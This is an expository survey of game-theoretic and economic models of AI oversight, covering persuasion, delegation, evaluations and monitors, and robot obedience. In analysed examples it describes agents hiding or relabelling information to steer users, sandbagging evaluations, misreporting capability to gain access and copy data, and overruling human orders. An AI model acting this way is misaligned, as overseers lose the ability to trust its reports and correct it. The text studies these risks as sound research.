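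Real reviewers also get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this for coding agents, treating human attention as limited. Each request uses some of that attention and makes the reviewer more likely to approve without looking, so the safest policy is for the agent to ask about only some of its actions. These results come from modelling on scored data, not from a study of reviewers, so the best rate of asking for real people is unknown. But fatigue gives the agent a reason to ask sparingly even if it gives no weight to the reviewer's time.

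### What the operator learns over repeated rounds

The operator sees what happens after each grasp, so she should revise her estimate of the hazard. In Tong's repeated game, the robot's proposals are either all hazardous or all safe, and she updates her estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence.

If the bracket is damaged, one grasp is enough to convince her to stop later grasps when the robot asks. A toppled stack or a dropped item never happens with a sound bracket, so either one makes her certain of the damage. Even a normal pick is twice as likely with a damaged bracket, so it raises her estimate from 30% to 46%, above the 34% threshold. But that grasp loses an average of 840 points.

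She needs more outcomes when each one reveals less. Tong proves that she needs between *L*/η and (*L* + *M*)/η rounds on average, where *L* is the distance from her starting estimate to the threshold in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), η is the average evidence from one outcome, and *M* is the most evidence a single outcome can add.

Suppose an executive starts with a 10% estimate that an agent's rewrites are harmful. Users complain in 60% of rounds if the rewrites are harmful and 40% if they aren't, and the average payoffs are the same as before. She needs four more rounds with complaints than without to pass the threshold. If the rewrites are harmful, this takes 20 rounds on average, within the theorem's bounds of about 19 and 24, and the expected harm is 20 × 840, or 16,800 points.

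The agent can speed this up by asking. Tong considers a human who understands that the agent asks only about hazards but takes this into account one round late. The first request therefore loses the pair 100 points without preventing the harm. After that, she stops every harmful proposal, and they lose 100 points each round instead of 840. If the pair value each round at 90% of the one before, asking scores higher than never asking as long as *b* is above about 13%.

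In the complaints example, a request prevents about 19 rounds of harm. In the warehouse example it prevents none, because the operator would have learned enough from the first grasp without it. Tong leaves open how the two ways of learning compare in general and which mixture of them is best.

Experience helps the executive much less if the hazard doesn't last. A coding agent, for example, may find a fault in one codebase and none in the next. If 30% of its proposals are harmful and each is independent of the last, she can learn that rate perfectly and her estimate of the risk will still be below the 34% threshold. Only the agent can tell her about the current proposal. She could still learn what the agent's requests mean, but only by letting some of the proposals it asks about go ahead.

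### Hiding information to help

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* studies agents that change what the human sees. An action counts as observation interference if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff, but given the human more information. Here, "more information" means that she could recreate the poorer observation from the richer one. For example, a log with lines blacked out contains less information than the full log.

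A helpful agent will often give its user more information rather than interfere with what she sees. In one example, the agent tries to install CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics chips, on a remote machine where logging is switched off. The installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the experiment is worth −1/2 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the agent switches logging on, she runs it only when the installation has worked, and she gets 1/2 on average. The best agent therefore reveals its own errors, although training on human approval can reward hiding them.

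Emmons and colleagues prove that an agent with no private information never needs to interfere when the human plays optimally. Their next example shows why private information changes this. A user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. Ten versions exist, but only some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. She gets 1 point for installing a version that works and 0 otherwise. The agent knows which versions are compatible, but it can only remove versions from her list.

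If six versions are available and two of them are compatible, a user who picks at random from the full list has a one-in-three chance of success. If the agent hides the four incompatible versions, she succeeds every time. She doesn't need to know that the agent has hidden anything, because any version she picks from the remaining list will work. In every optimal policy pair for this game, the agent hides versions.

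#### Single actions and whole policies

This seems to conflict with the principle that free information never makes a decision worse. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by distinguishing what an action hides from what the agent's whole policy reveals.

Hiding version 11, taken by itself, gives the user less information than showing it. But if she knows that the agent hides exactly the incompatible versions, she can tell from the shorter list which versions will work, and she couldn't tell that from the full list. She no longer learns which incompatible versions are available, but she has no use for that. An agent that hid versions at random would be interfering under both definitions, because its policy would remove information and add none.

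Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy pair in which the agent does not interfere at the level of its whole policy. The idea behind the proof is that if the agent switches to a more informative policy, the human can always ignore the extra information and act as she did before. The switch therefore never leaves her worse off, provided that she knows the agent's policy and can ignore information without effort or error.

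Emmons and colleagues also prove that an unlimited channel from the agent to the human removes the need for interference by single actions. In the package example, the agent could show the full list and say which versions are compatible. This resembles the file deletion game, in which a full report from the agent removed the need to bypass the user. They caution that the theorem assumes that communication takes no time or effort and that the human understands the messages. In practice, reading takes time, and people and AI systems misunderstand each other, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to remain relevant even for agents that can send text.

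#### Hiding information to learn what she wants

The agent may also interfere to get information *from* the human. In another example, a user chooses between two computers for a job. Both happen to have ordinary processors, but of different brands, and she has a weak preference between them. The agent will later have to choose for her between an ordinary machine and one built around graphics chips. She cares much more about that difference, but the agent doesn't know which type she prefers.

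If the agent relabels the two machines so that one appears to have graphics chips, her choice reveals which kind of machine she prefers. Getting her favourite brand now is worth 1 point, and getting the right kind of machine later is worth 10. If her preferences are equally likely to go either way, the relabelling on average lowers her score by 1/2 a point in the first choice and raises it by 5 in the second.

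This raises her payoff but gives her a false description of what she is choosing, and many users would object if they found out. A shared payoff does not rule this out unless it includes a penalty for misleading her. If the two can exchange messages, the agent doesn't need the trick, because she can tell it what she prefers. She could also use her choice of machine as a code for her preference, but Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible that people would.

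### When more information leads to worse choices

All of this assumes that knowing more never makes the human's decisions worse. Emmons and colleagues drop this assumption by using Boltzmann rationality, a common model of human error. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected value). When β is 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option more reliably. She therefore makes more errors when the options are close in expected value.

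Suppose a user has to choose between two flags, or settings, for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The agent can show her a short summary that identifies the better flag, or the full manual, which also gives the size of the difference. If she reads only the summary, the better flag has an expected value of 4.

At β = 1, the results are as follows.

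| The user reads | If the better flag is worth 7, she errs | If it is worth 1, she errs | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.1% of the time | 27% of the time | 3.86 |
| Summary | 1.8% of the time | 1.8% of the time | 3.93 |

The manual's figure is ½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × e/(e + 1), and the summary's is 4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1). The manual makes her more careful when the choice matters a lot and less careful when it matters little. At this value of β, she loses more from being less careful than she gains from being more careful, so the best agent gives her the summary, even though neither she nor the agent has private information.

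The summary's advantage is under 2%, and when β is below about 0.77, the manual is better. At β = 0.1, the manual gives 2.60 and the summary 2.39. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that if β is low enough, extra information does no harm on average. If β is high enough, information that only tells her *how much* better the best option is lowers her payoff. They call this counterintuitive because the more rational user is the one who needs protecting from the details.

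The example is also weaker evidence for short reports than it seems. Emmons and colleagues say the manual is more complicated and easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't depend on its length. A one-line message stating both values would have the same effect. The result shows that people who make this kind of error can do worse with more facts, but whether overseers make it is an empirical question.

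#### The product-choice simulation

Emmons and colleagues also ran a simulation to see how much an agent should hide. A user chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two scores drawn at random between 0 and 1. The user sees only the first score, and the agent sees the second score for some of the products. The agent can hide products from her but can't tell her anything, and she makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on the scores she sees. The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

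When the agent knew the second score for two products and the user chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four products and in effect choosing for her. Hiding many products worked less well as she became more rational, because it wasted what she knew. When the agent had no private information, every hidden product lowered the payoff, and the number worth hiding rose as the agent knew more.

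The expected payoffs in the two extreme cases follow directly from the rules. The table assumes that the agent knows the second score for two products.

| Products hidden | User picks at random | User always picks the best score she sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

For the fully rational user, hiding one product adds only about 0.02. If the agent told her the two scores it knows, and she added them to her own, she would get about 1.40. Telling her the scores works better because it gives her more information without removing any options. For the user who picks at random, the scores are useless, and she does best when the agent leaves her only one option. So whether the agent should inform a user or choose for her depends heavily on how well she uses information, which the agent has to estimate.

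#### When attention is costly

People may also make mistakes because they decide reading everything isn't worth the effort. In *Attention Management*, the economists Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) study how a well-meaning sender should inform such a reader. They prove that giving the reader full information is always best only if there is a single issue to learn about. If there are several, the sender can sometimes get the reader to focus on the important ones by withholding information about the others.

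*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) gives the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam in which the answer to each question is "true", "false" or "uncertain". The student loses more marks the further off her answer is. If learning takes little effort, the teacher should tell her everything. As it takes more effort, the teacher should first downplay, by presenting some true or false answers as uncertain, and later exaggerate, by presenting uncertain answers as true or false. If learning takes too much effort, the student ignores whatever the teacher provides.

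The theorem gives an agent a reason to filter its reports only in some cases. The warehouse operator has one thing to learn, which is whether the bracket is damaged, so the theorem gives the robot no reason to withhold it. The teacher example also assumes that the teacher cares only about the student's marks and not about her effort. If the teacher weighed that effort as the student does, it would be best to offer her everything, because she would skip exactly what the teacher wanted her to skip. So an agent has this kind of reason to withhold information if its designers reward it only for the quality of the overseer's decisions, but not if it fully shares her goals, including her wish to save time.

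A sender that chooses each message as it goes may also exaggerate. Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, find that even a sender who wants the same decisions as the reader will exaggerate to get her attention, so both can gain if the sender commits to a reporting rule in advance. For example, a coding agent might describe every moderate risk as severe so that the executive reads about it. She would then learn to discount its warnings, including the accurate ones. A fixed rule about which risks count as severe would avoid this, if the agent kept to it.

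### Why helpful filtering is hard to recognise

A user who sees two versions of CUDA on her list can't tell why the others are missing. They may be unavailable, or the agent may have hidden them, either because they wouldn't work or because it wants her to install one of the remaining two for some other reason. She also can't tell why a summary leaves out a detail or why a robot doesn't ask a question.

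Emmons and colleagues show that a human who knows the agent's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, however much the agent hides, so they call the behaviour interference rather than deception. If she is unsure of the policy, she needs accurate beliefs about which policies are likely. But an overseer who is trying to find out whether the agent shares her goals lacks those beliefs.

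They suggest that AI systems could tell users when they have filtered something and let users override it. This would keep most of the benefit of a short list, since the user could accept it when she is busy and open the full one when the choice matters. She would also learn that the agent had hidden four versions, but not whether they were really incompatible, because only the agent has that information. To find out, she would have to install one of them or get the facts from a source that the agent doesn't control.

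## What reports are worth when goals may differ

The agent that hid four versions of CUDA had the same goal as its user. An overseer who cannot assume that her agent shares her goals has to decide how much of its report to believe. She can also do without a report, by deciding from what she already knows or by letting the agent decide. Economists have compared these options for more than forty years, mostly for human advisers, and their models give exact answers in simple cases.

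### Why a slightly biased agent gives vague reports

A coding agent knows what share θ of a company's spare server capacity a job needs. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The overseer chooses a share *a* and loses (*a* − θ)², so she wants to allot exactly what the job needs. The agent loses (*a* − θ − 0.05)², so it wants her to allot 0.05 more than that. Both of them know about this bias. The agent's report is cheap talk, meaning that it affects their losses only through the share she chooses.

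The agent cannot credibly report the exact number. If she believed its figures, it would add 0.05 to each one, and if she then subtracted 0.05, it would add more. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in every equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, the agent in effect divides the range into intervals and reports only which one θ falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

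With a bias of 0.05, the most informative equilibrium has three messages.

| Message | θ lies between | She allots |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 and 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 and 1 | 0.73 |

At each cut-off, the agent is indifferent between the messages on either side. When θ is 0.133, for example, the agent wants 0.183, which is halfway between what she allots after "low" and after "medium". Each interval is 0.2 (four times the bias) wider than the one below it, so high reports are less precise than low ones, and a fourth interval would not fit.

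Her average loss is about 0.016. Without a report she would allot 0.5 every time and lose an average of 1/12, or about 0.083, so these vague messages remove about four fifths of the loss. The messages become less informative as the bias grows, and at a bias of 0.25 they carry no information. The three-message equilibrium is the best case. In another equilibrium, she ignores whatever the agent reports, so the agent has no reason to make its reports informative.

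### When to hand over the decision

If the agent sets the allotment itself, it picks θ + 0.05 and she loses only 0.0025, less than a sixth of what she loses with the best reports. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal does better by delegating to a better informed agent than by asking for its advice, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In the server example, delegating beats deciding alone for any bias below about 0.29. Reports carry information only when the bias is below 0.25, and throughout that range she does better by letting the agent decide than by relying on its reports.

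Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is awkward for anyone who wants an overseer to keep an off switch. The veto probably hurts the principal because an agent that expects one adjusts its proposals to avoid it, so they reveal less.

The result is weaker for decisions to approve or reject. An agent that is slightly too keen to approve plans will recommend all the good ones and a few poor ones. The recommended plans are still good on average, so the overseer follows the advice, and the same plans go ahead as if the agent had decided. *Accept or Reject* derives this equivalence for a principal with no information of her own, so it does not cover the chief executive, who knows things the agent doesn't.

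#### When the overseer doesn't know the bias

Dessein's comparison also assumes that the principal knows how biased the agent is. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the bias in the server example is 0.5 instead of 0.05. The expected loss from delegating is then ⅔ × 0.0025 + ⅓ × 0.25, or about 0.085, which is slightly more than the expected loss from deciding with no report at all.

The overseer now does better with a vague report than with full delegation. In one equilibrium, the agent reports only "low" or "high". An agent with a bias of 0.5 always reports "high", while one with a bias of 0.05 reports "low" when θ is below about 0.33 and "high" otherwise. The overseer allots 0.16 after "low" and 0.59 after "high", and loses about 0.052 on average. She can trust "low" because the agent with the larger bias would never send it.

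The overseer's loss is lower still if she limits what the agent may take. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies AI agents whose goals and abilities the overseer doesn't know. It shows that when the possible biases are not too large, her best limit is 1 − √E[*b*²], where E[*b*²] is the average squared bias. In this example the limit is 0.71 and her loss is 0.041.

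| Arrangement | Bias is 0.05 | One-in-three chance that it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer decides with no report | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Overseer decides after a vague report | 0.016 | 0.052 |
| Agent decides | 0.0025 | 0.085 |
| Agent decides, up to a limit | 0.0023 | 0.041 |

Bergemann and colleagues prove that, in such cases, the overseer gains nothing by asking the agent how biased it is and adjusting the limit to match. They also prove that no menu of permissions does better than the single limit. The overseer wants to give a more biased agent a tighter limit, but that agent wants a looser one, so it would never choose the option meant for it.

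#### An experiment with people

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested people in a similar position. A manager chose among three projects, and only the worker knew the circumstances. In three of the four possible states, the manager and worker wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager earned 120 from project A, 80 from B and 10 from C, while the worker earned 10, 80 and 120. The manager could ask the worker for a message or delegate the choice, and if she delegated, she could forbid some projects. In theory, a manager who delegates should allow all three projects if the chance of conflict is below 30%, forbid C if it is between 30% and about 48%, and allow only A above that.

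Managers imposed tighter restrictions as conflict became more likely, but their choice between asking and delegating was not clearly related to the likelihood of conflict. Workers almost always told the truth when interests were aligned and distorted their messages when interests conflicted. Messages were therefore more informative than the simplest equilibria predict, but the manager could not rely on them in the state where the worker wanted to mislead her. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few trusting managers may be enough to keep messages informative, because such managers give strategic workers a reason to preserve a language that is useful when interests align. Researchers have also tested language models as biased advisers, and the models do not necessarily behave as people do.

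### Limiting which cases an agent can influence

A spending limit restricts how far an agent can go in any one case. The overseer can instead restrict the cases in which the agent has any influence. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) propose this in *Friend or Foe* for an AI that is either aligned with its user or wants to harm her.

In their example, a medical decision-maker knows that a risky treatment helps 40% of patients. She gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it and loses 1 for treating one who doesn't. Treating everyone would lose an average of 0.2 per patient, so without the AI she treats nobody and gets 0. She then gives the AI an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks it what share of each group needs treatment.

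At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, so she gains 0.4. But a hostile AI could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches what she already knows. She treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6. If the attribute is this informative, she should trust the AI only if she is more than 60% sure that it is aligned.

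She can limit how much she stands to gain or lose by using an attribute that singles out only a small group of patients. Suppose the group is slightly less than 20% of patients. The AI cannot claim that half of everyone else needs treatment, because the overall rate would then exceed 40%. It can only get her to treat the small group, so she gains or loses at most about 0.2. Of these three options, her best choice is to ignore the AI if its chance of being aligned is below 50%, use the small group if it is between 50% and 67%, and trust the AI fully if it is above 67%.

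Fudenberg and Liang call this kind of compromise a hedge point. They find that it exists only when between a third and two thirds of a group need treatment. Outside that range, a designer who weighs the best and worst cases against each other should either trust the AI fully or give it no information. Their worst case is an AI that knows everything and aims to do as much harm as possible. An agent that only seeks a little too much server capacity would do less damage.

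### When the agent can commit to a reporting rule

An agent that wants approval for every plan gets nothing from cheap talk, because it recommends them all. It can do much better if it commits in advance to a rule for what it will report. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a numerical example of a prosecutor and a judge, and the same numbers apply to an overseer approving plans.

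Suppose 30% of an agent's plans are safe. The overseer gets 1 point for approving a safe plan or rejecting an unsafe one, and 0 otherwise. With no information, she rejects every plan. The agent commits to recommending every safe plan and three sevenths of the unsafe ones, and to reporting the rest as unsafe. The overseer knows this rule.

Out of 100 plans, it recommends 30 safe ones and 30 unsafe ones. Half of the recommended plans are safe, which is just enough for her to approve them. She approves all 60, knowing that only 30 are safe. She is right about 30 of these and all 40 that she rejects, for a total of 70, the same number as if she had rejected everything.

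The agent would have gotten 30 approvals with full honesty and none with cheap talk. The overseer never has a false belief. When she approves a plan, she correctly believes it has a 50% chance of being safe. Her decisions change, but she is no better off.

The same thing happens with the action worth +4 or −6 with equal odds. If the agent recommends every good action and two thirds of the bad ones, the overseer is willing to approve every recommendation. She then approves 83% of the time and gets 0 on average, the same as if she ignored the agent. An honest agent would have given her an average of 2.

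#### Many plans at once

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) asks how much the overseer can gain when the report covers many facts. In its model, an AI sees a string of *n* bits and commits to a reporting rule. The human gets a point for every bit she guesses correctly, and the AI gets a point for every bit she guesses to be 1. Each bit could stand for a plan, with 1 meaning the plan is safe.

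If she would guess *R*₀ bits correctly without a report, she guesses at most (*n* + *R*₀)/2 correctly with one. The report can therefore remove no more than half of her errors. She can always get at least half of the bits right on her own, so her score rises by at most 50%. If the bits are independent, her score doesn't rise at all. With ten independent plans, each 30% likely to be safe, she gets seven right on average with or without the AI's help.

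She can gain only if the bits are correlated, because a misaligned AI does best by leaving her exactly undecided about each unsafe plan it wants approved. When plans are related, a report about one is also evidence about the others, so the AI may be unable to leave her undecided about all of them. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit case in which her score rises by a factor of 39/31, or about 26%. They also show that the possible gain is small when the bits are close to independent.

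The 50% figure is an upper limit on her gain, and she may gain nothing. It is also based on the assumption that when several rules are equally good for the AI, it uses the one that is best for her. Competition among AIs may help her more. Yachbes and Tardos describe work by Collina and colleagues (2025) on several AIs with different goals advising the same person. If some weighted average of the AIs' goals comes close to hers, competition among them can serve her almost as well as an aligned AI would.

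#### Can an AI agent commit?

Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that committing to a reporting rule is realistic in some settings. Courts require prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and researchers have to register clinical trials before they enrol patients. Nobody enforces such a rule on an AI agent. But a model's weights stay fixed between updates and many copies follow the same policy, so an overseer who later checks enough cases could estimate the rule it follows. Her estimate will be less reliable if the model predicts when she will check and reports differently in those cases.

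An agent can sometimes influence its overseer even when it is only partly committed to a reporting rule. Frechette (2017) describes an experimental design in which a sender announces a rule for choosing its message, sees the facts and may then secretly revise the message. The receiver gets the message from the announced rule with probability ρ and the revised one otherwise. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a similar problem, in which a leader may secretly replace a central bank's official report.

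In the approval example, an agent that can revise its message will always switch to recommending the plan. It can compensate by announcing a stricter rule. As long as ρ is at least 4/7 (about 57%), the agent still gets 60% of plans approved, though at exactly 4/7 the announced rule has to be perfectly honest. Below that, even an honest rule is not enough, and the overseer rejects everything. Doubt therefore doesn't reduce the agent's approvals until it passes this threshold. The overseer is right about 70 plans out of 100 in both cases.

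### Evidence the agent can withhold but not forge

So far the overseer has had no way to check a message. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) started a different line of work in which an agent can withhold information but cannot lie, as Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) explains. A signed test log might fit this description if the AI can withhold it but cannot falsify it.

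Suppose a log gives a plan a score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely, and the agent wants the overseer to think the score is as high as possible. If she inferred nothing from silence, she would assume a score of 0.5 whenever the agent didn't show its log. Any agent with a higher score would then show its log. The remaining silent agents would average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would show theirs too, and the same reasoning would repeat at each lower average. In the end, only an agent with the lowest score has no reason to show its log. The overseer can therefore infer the lowest score from silence, and she learns the score in every case without having to trust the agent.

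This unravelling depends on the overseer being sure that the agent has a log. If there is a 10% chance that it has none, it may be silent because it has nothing to show, and agents with scores below about 0.24 stay silent. If the chance is 50%, the cut-off rises to about 0.41. The overseer also has to know which way the agent wants to influence her, be able to read what it shows her, and treat silence with suspicion. If producing evidence takes effort or resources, an agent may stay silent for that reason alone.

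Unravelling fails for the login rewrite for another reason. It works when the agent can prove the facts that help its case, but there is no short proof that code is free of hidden faults, just as there was none for the cat pictures. Unravelling would work if the agent wanted to stop the rewrite, because it would then gain by showing the faulty lines.

An overseer can sometimes reverse this by asking for positive evidence, such as a set of passing tests, and rejecting any plan without it. But evidence that can't be forged gives her much less protection if the agent decides what to measure. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a sender who chooses which investigation to run and can then hide the results but not falsify them. If the receiver knows which investigation was chosen, the outcomes are the same as under full commitment. The agent in the approval example could choose a test that every safe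 plan passes along with three sevenths of the unsafe ones, and the overseer would again approve 60 plans and judge 70 of the 100 correctly.

### Making honesty and obedience worthwhile

The overseer can commit to a rule too. Suppose she announces that she will approve recommended plans only if at least 90% of them are safe, which she can measure over time. The agent's best rule is then to recommend the 30 safe plans and only about 3 unsafe ones. She is now right about 97 plans out of 100 instead of 70, even though the agent's goal has not changed.

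Mechanism design, a branch of economics, usually studies how to get people to report honestly to a designer who then carries out the decision herself. Bergemann and colleagues consider an AI that reports and then acts, so the designer needs it to be both honest and obedient. The AI has private information about what it wants, what it can do and what it can find out. The designer commits to a rule that uses the AI's report to set its instructions, along with rewards or permissions. A report can be anything the AI does before the designer sets these terms, including how it performs on an evaluation.

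Checking honesty and obedience separately is not enough, because an agent may gain from misreporting and then disobeying even if it would gain from neither alone. Suppose a developer gives weak agents full access to a network and keeps strong ones in a sandbox. A strong agent might value the outcomes as follows.

| | Then follows instructions | Then disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that it is strong | 2 | 0 |
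| Reports that it is weak | 1 | 5 |

An agent that reports honestly does better by obeying, because the sandbox blocks anything else, and an agent that intends to obey does better by reporting honestly. But if an agent hides its strength, gets full access and then uses it to copy data, its payoff is 5. Testing for dishonesty and disobedience separately would not reveal this problem, so a mechanism also has to rule out the two together (a double deviation).

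#### What evaluations can reveal

An overseer can partly verify an agent's abilities. An agent can withhold evidence of an ability by failing a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but it cannot forge that evidence by passing a test that is beyond it. Bergemann and colleagues use this to work out when an evaluation can both measure agents' abilities and protect the overseer from misaligned agents.

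In the server example, suppose an agent with capability *c* can use at most a share *c* of the servers. If the overseer knew *c* and the agent's bias *b*, she would set its limit at 1 − *b*, which would constrain the agent only if it was below *c*. In practice she sees only a score, and the agent can score anywhere up to *c*.

Suppose first that more capable agents are less biased, with *b* = 0.5 − 0.4*c*. An agent with capability 0.5 has a bias of 0.3 and can do no more than 0.5 anyway. An agent with capability 1 has a bias of 0.1 and should have a limit of 0.9. Because a higher test score brings a looser limit, the strong agent has no reason to fail deliberately. The weaker, more biased agent cannot score high enough to appear strong, so the overseer does as well as if she knew everything.

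Now suppose that more capable agents are *more* biased, with *b* = 0.4*c* − 0.1. An agent with capability 0.8 should have a limit of 0.78, and one with capability 1 should have a limit of 0.70. The stronger agent can therefore get a looser limit by scoring 0.8. The overseer does best to set a single limit for all agents, about 0.75 if capability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so she gains nothing from the evaluation. In mixed cases, where only agents of middling capability are badly biased, she can give those agents a common limit and relax it for agents that prove they are more capable.

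The calculation requires the overseer to know how bias varies with capability, even though she knows neither the bias nor the capability of the particular agent she oversees. That is a strong assumption about current AI systems. The calculation also implies that a good evaluation score is reassuring only if there is independent reason to think that more capable models are better aligned.

#### A weak monitor for a strong agent

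An overseer may also hand some of the work to a weaker AI that she trusts more. Bergemann and colleagues consider a monitor that can tell how biased the strong agent is, perhaps by reading its reasoning, but doesn't know θ and has a bias of its own. They compare three levels of authority. At the first, the monitor can approve the agent or impose a fixed allotment of 0.5. At the second, it can choose which allotments to permit, and at the third, it can set the agent's rewards.

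With a monitor whose bias is 0.1, their formulas give the following losses for the human.

| The monitor can | Strong agent unbiased | Strong agent's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or impose 0.5 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Choose what to permit | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that sets rewards makes the strong agent do exactly what the monitor wants. This improves the behavior of a biased agent but makes an unbiased one behave worse. If the strong agent has less than about a 9% chance of being biased, the human should let the monitor only approve or reject. Between 9% and 12%, she should let it set permissions, and above 12%, she should let it set rewards. The more biased the monitor is, the less authority it should have. Dessein had already found that a principal sometimes does best by delegating to an intermediary.

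Bergemann and colleagues then construct a menu of reward schedules that gives the human a loss of zero, even though she knows only an upper bound on the monitor's bias. Each schedule cancels out one particular level of bias in the strong agent. If the monitor picks the wrong schedule, the strong agent will sometimes prefer an extreme action that is terrible for both the monitor and the human. The monitor therefore always picks the right schedule, and the extreme action never happens.

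This depends on the monitor judging the strong agent correctly. If the monitor's bias is at most 0.1, the extreme action must be above about 1.56, on a scale where the right answer is never above 1. A monitor that underestimates the strong agent's bias by 0.2 then produces an average loss of about 0.12, worse than the 0.083 from using no agent. In a real system, an extreme action could also do damage that squared error does not measure.

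#### Do the assumptions hold?

All of these mechanisms require the overseer to keep her word after she has seen the report. In the evaluation example, she has no reason to break her promise when capable agents are less biased, because the limit she promised is also the one she would choose once she knows the score. When they are more biased, she would want to tighten the limit for a high scorer, but she can avoid the temptation by not using the score. The mixed cases do need commitment, because she has to leave some agents with looser limits than she would like. Bergemann and colleagues cite Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) on when voluntary disclosure can achieve the same results without commitment.

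Commitment is harder to sustain over time. The model has one report and one set of terms, but real developers revise an agent's permissions as they learn from its behaviour. If an agent expects honesty now to bring tighter limits later, it has a reason to hide its abilities even if the current terms reward honesty.

The mechanisms that use rewards also require an agent that values rewards alongside its own goals and a designer who can make those rewards as large as she likes at no cost. She can then use agents to check each other by scoring each report on how well it predicts the others. In one example with two agents, honesty raises an agent's expected score by 2/9 whatever it has seen, provided that the other is honest. But the same example has another equilibrium, in which one agent always sends one report and the other always sends the opposite one. Neither would gain by changing its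 report alone, and the overseer would learn nothing.

It is also unclear what it would mean for an AI to want a reward. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an AI's preferences could be whatever its training has reinforced, or just a short description of choices stable enough to look like preferences. Either way, a deployed model might not give up something it is disposed to pursue for a numerical reward its developer promises. During training, a reward changes the model's future behavior, which differs from paying an agent whose goals stay the same. They also note that a model could misreport without anticipating any reward, because developers correct the misconduct they detect and undetected misconduct persists.

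Permissions depend much less than rewards on what the agent values. If the server software refuses any request above 0.71, the agent cannot exceed the limit, whatever its goals. The results about limits and evaluations are therefore easier to apply than the results about rewards, as long as the agent cannot get around the software. A developer could also try to train an agent to accept correction whatever it knows. If that worked, the developer would not need to reward it for obeying.

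## Should an agent accept correction when it knows better?

Suppose a chief executive orders her coding agent to stop halfway through a change. The agent knows from files she has never opened that stopping now will leave customer records in two incompatible formats. It could obey, finish the change anyway, or tell her about the records and then do as she says. A game-theoretic model can identify the best choice once the modeler specifies what each party wants and knows. Developers have to choose the agent's disposition before they know these things, when its goals may be wrong in ways that nobody has noticed.

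### The case for sometimes disobeying

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot can do better by following its best estimate of what a person wants than by following her literal orders. In their model, a human repeatedly gives a robot orders, and the robot chooses whether to comply. Both want the same outcomes, but only the human knows her preferences, so the robot has to learn them from her orders, which are sometimes mistaken. The "autonomy advantage" is the extra value the robot gets on average by using its own judgement instead of always obeying. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never has a negative advantage, and that it obeys every order only if the human never makes a mistake.

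Suppose a coding agent publishes one software release a day. Its user prefers either quick releases or fully tested ones, with equal odds, and 20% of the time she orders the wrong kind by mistake. The right kind is worth 1 point and the wrong kind 0. An agent that always obeys earns 0.8 points a day. An agent that learns her preference from her orders will obey the first one, but after two orders for quick releases it will overrule a third for a tested one, because the odds are still four to one that she prefers quick releases. In time it earns close to 1 point a day and obeys about 80% of her orders, the ones that are right.

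The human in this model sees the same world as the robot, so her mistakes don't come from missing facts. The robot's task is harder when they do. An executive who approves the login rewrite may not know about the race condition. An agent that assumes she does will conclude that she doesn't mind failed logins, and it may take more such risks for her later. To learn from her orders, the agent has to know what she had seen when she gave them. It could also tell her about the race condition, but the robot in the model cannot send messages.

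The advantage also depends on the agent having the right model of the user's preferences. Suppose she never makes a mistake. She wants tested releases on the 20% of days when a large customer is installing the software, and quick ones otherwise, but the agent's model leaves out customers. The agent sees the same mix of orders as before and overrules the same ones. It now earns 0.8 points a day, while an obedient agent would earn 1.

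Milli and colleagues found this problem in simulations. Robots whose models lacked features that mattered to the human disobeyed too often, and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Irrelevant extra features made robots more obedient and did no lasting harm. A robot could obey every order for an initial period and use those orders to check its model. A check on ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features. It would not catch the problem with the releases, because it tests whether the robot's model can explain each order on its own, and here the model can. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

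### When the uncertainty runs out

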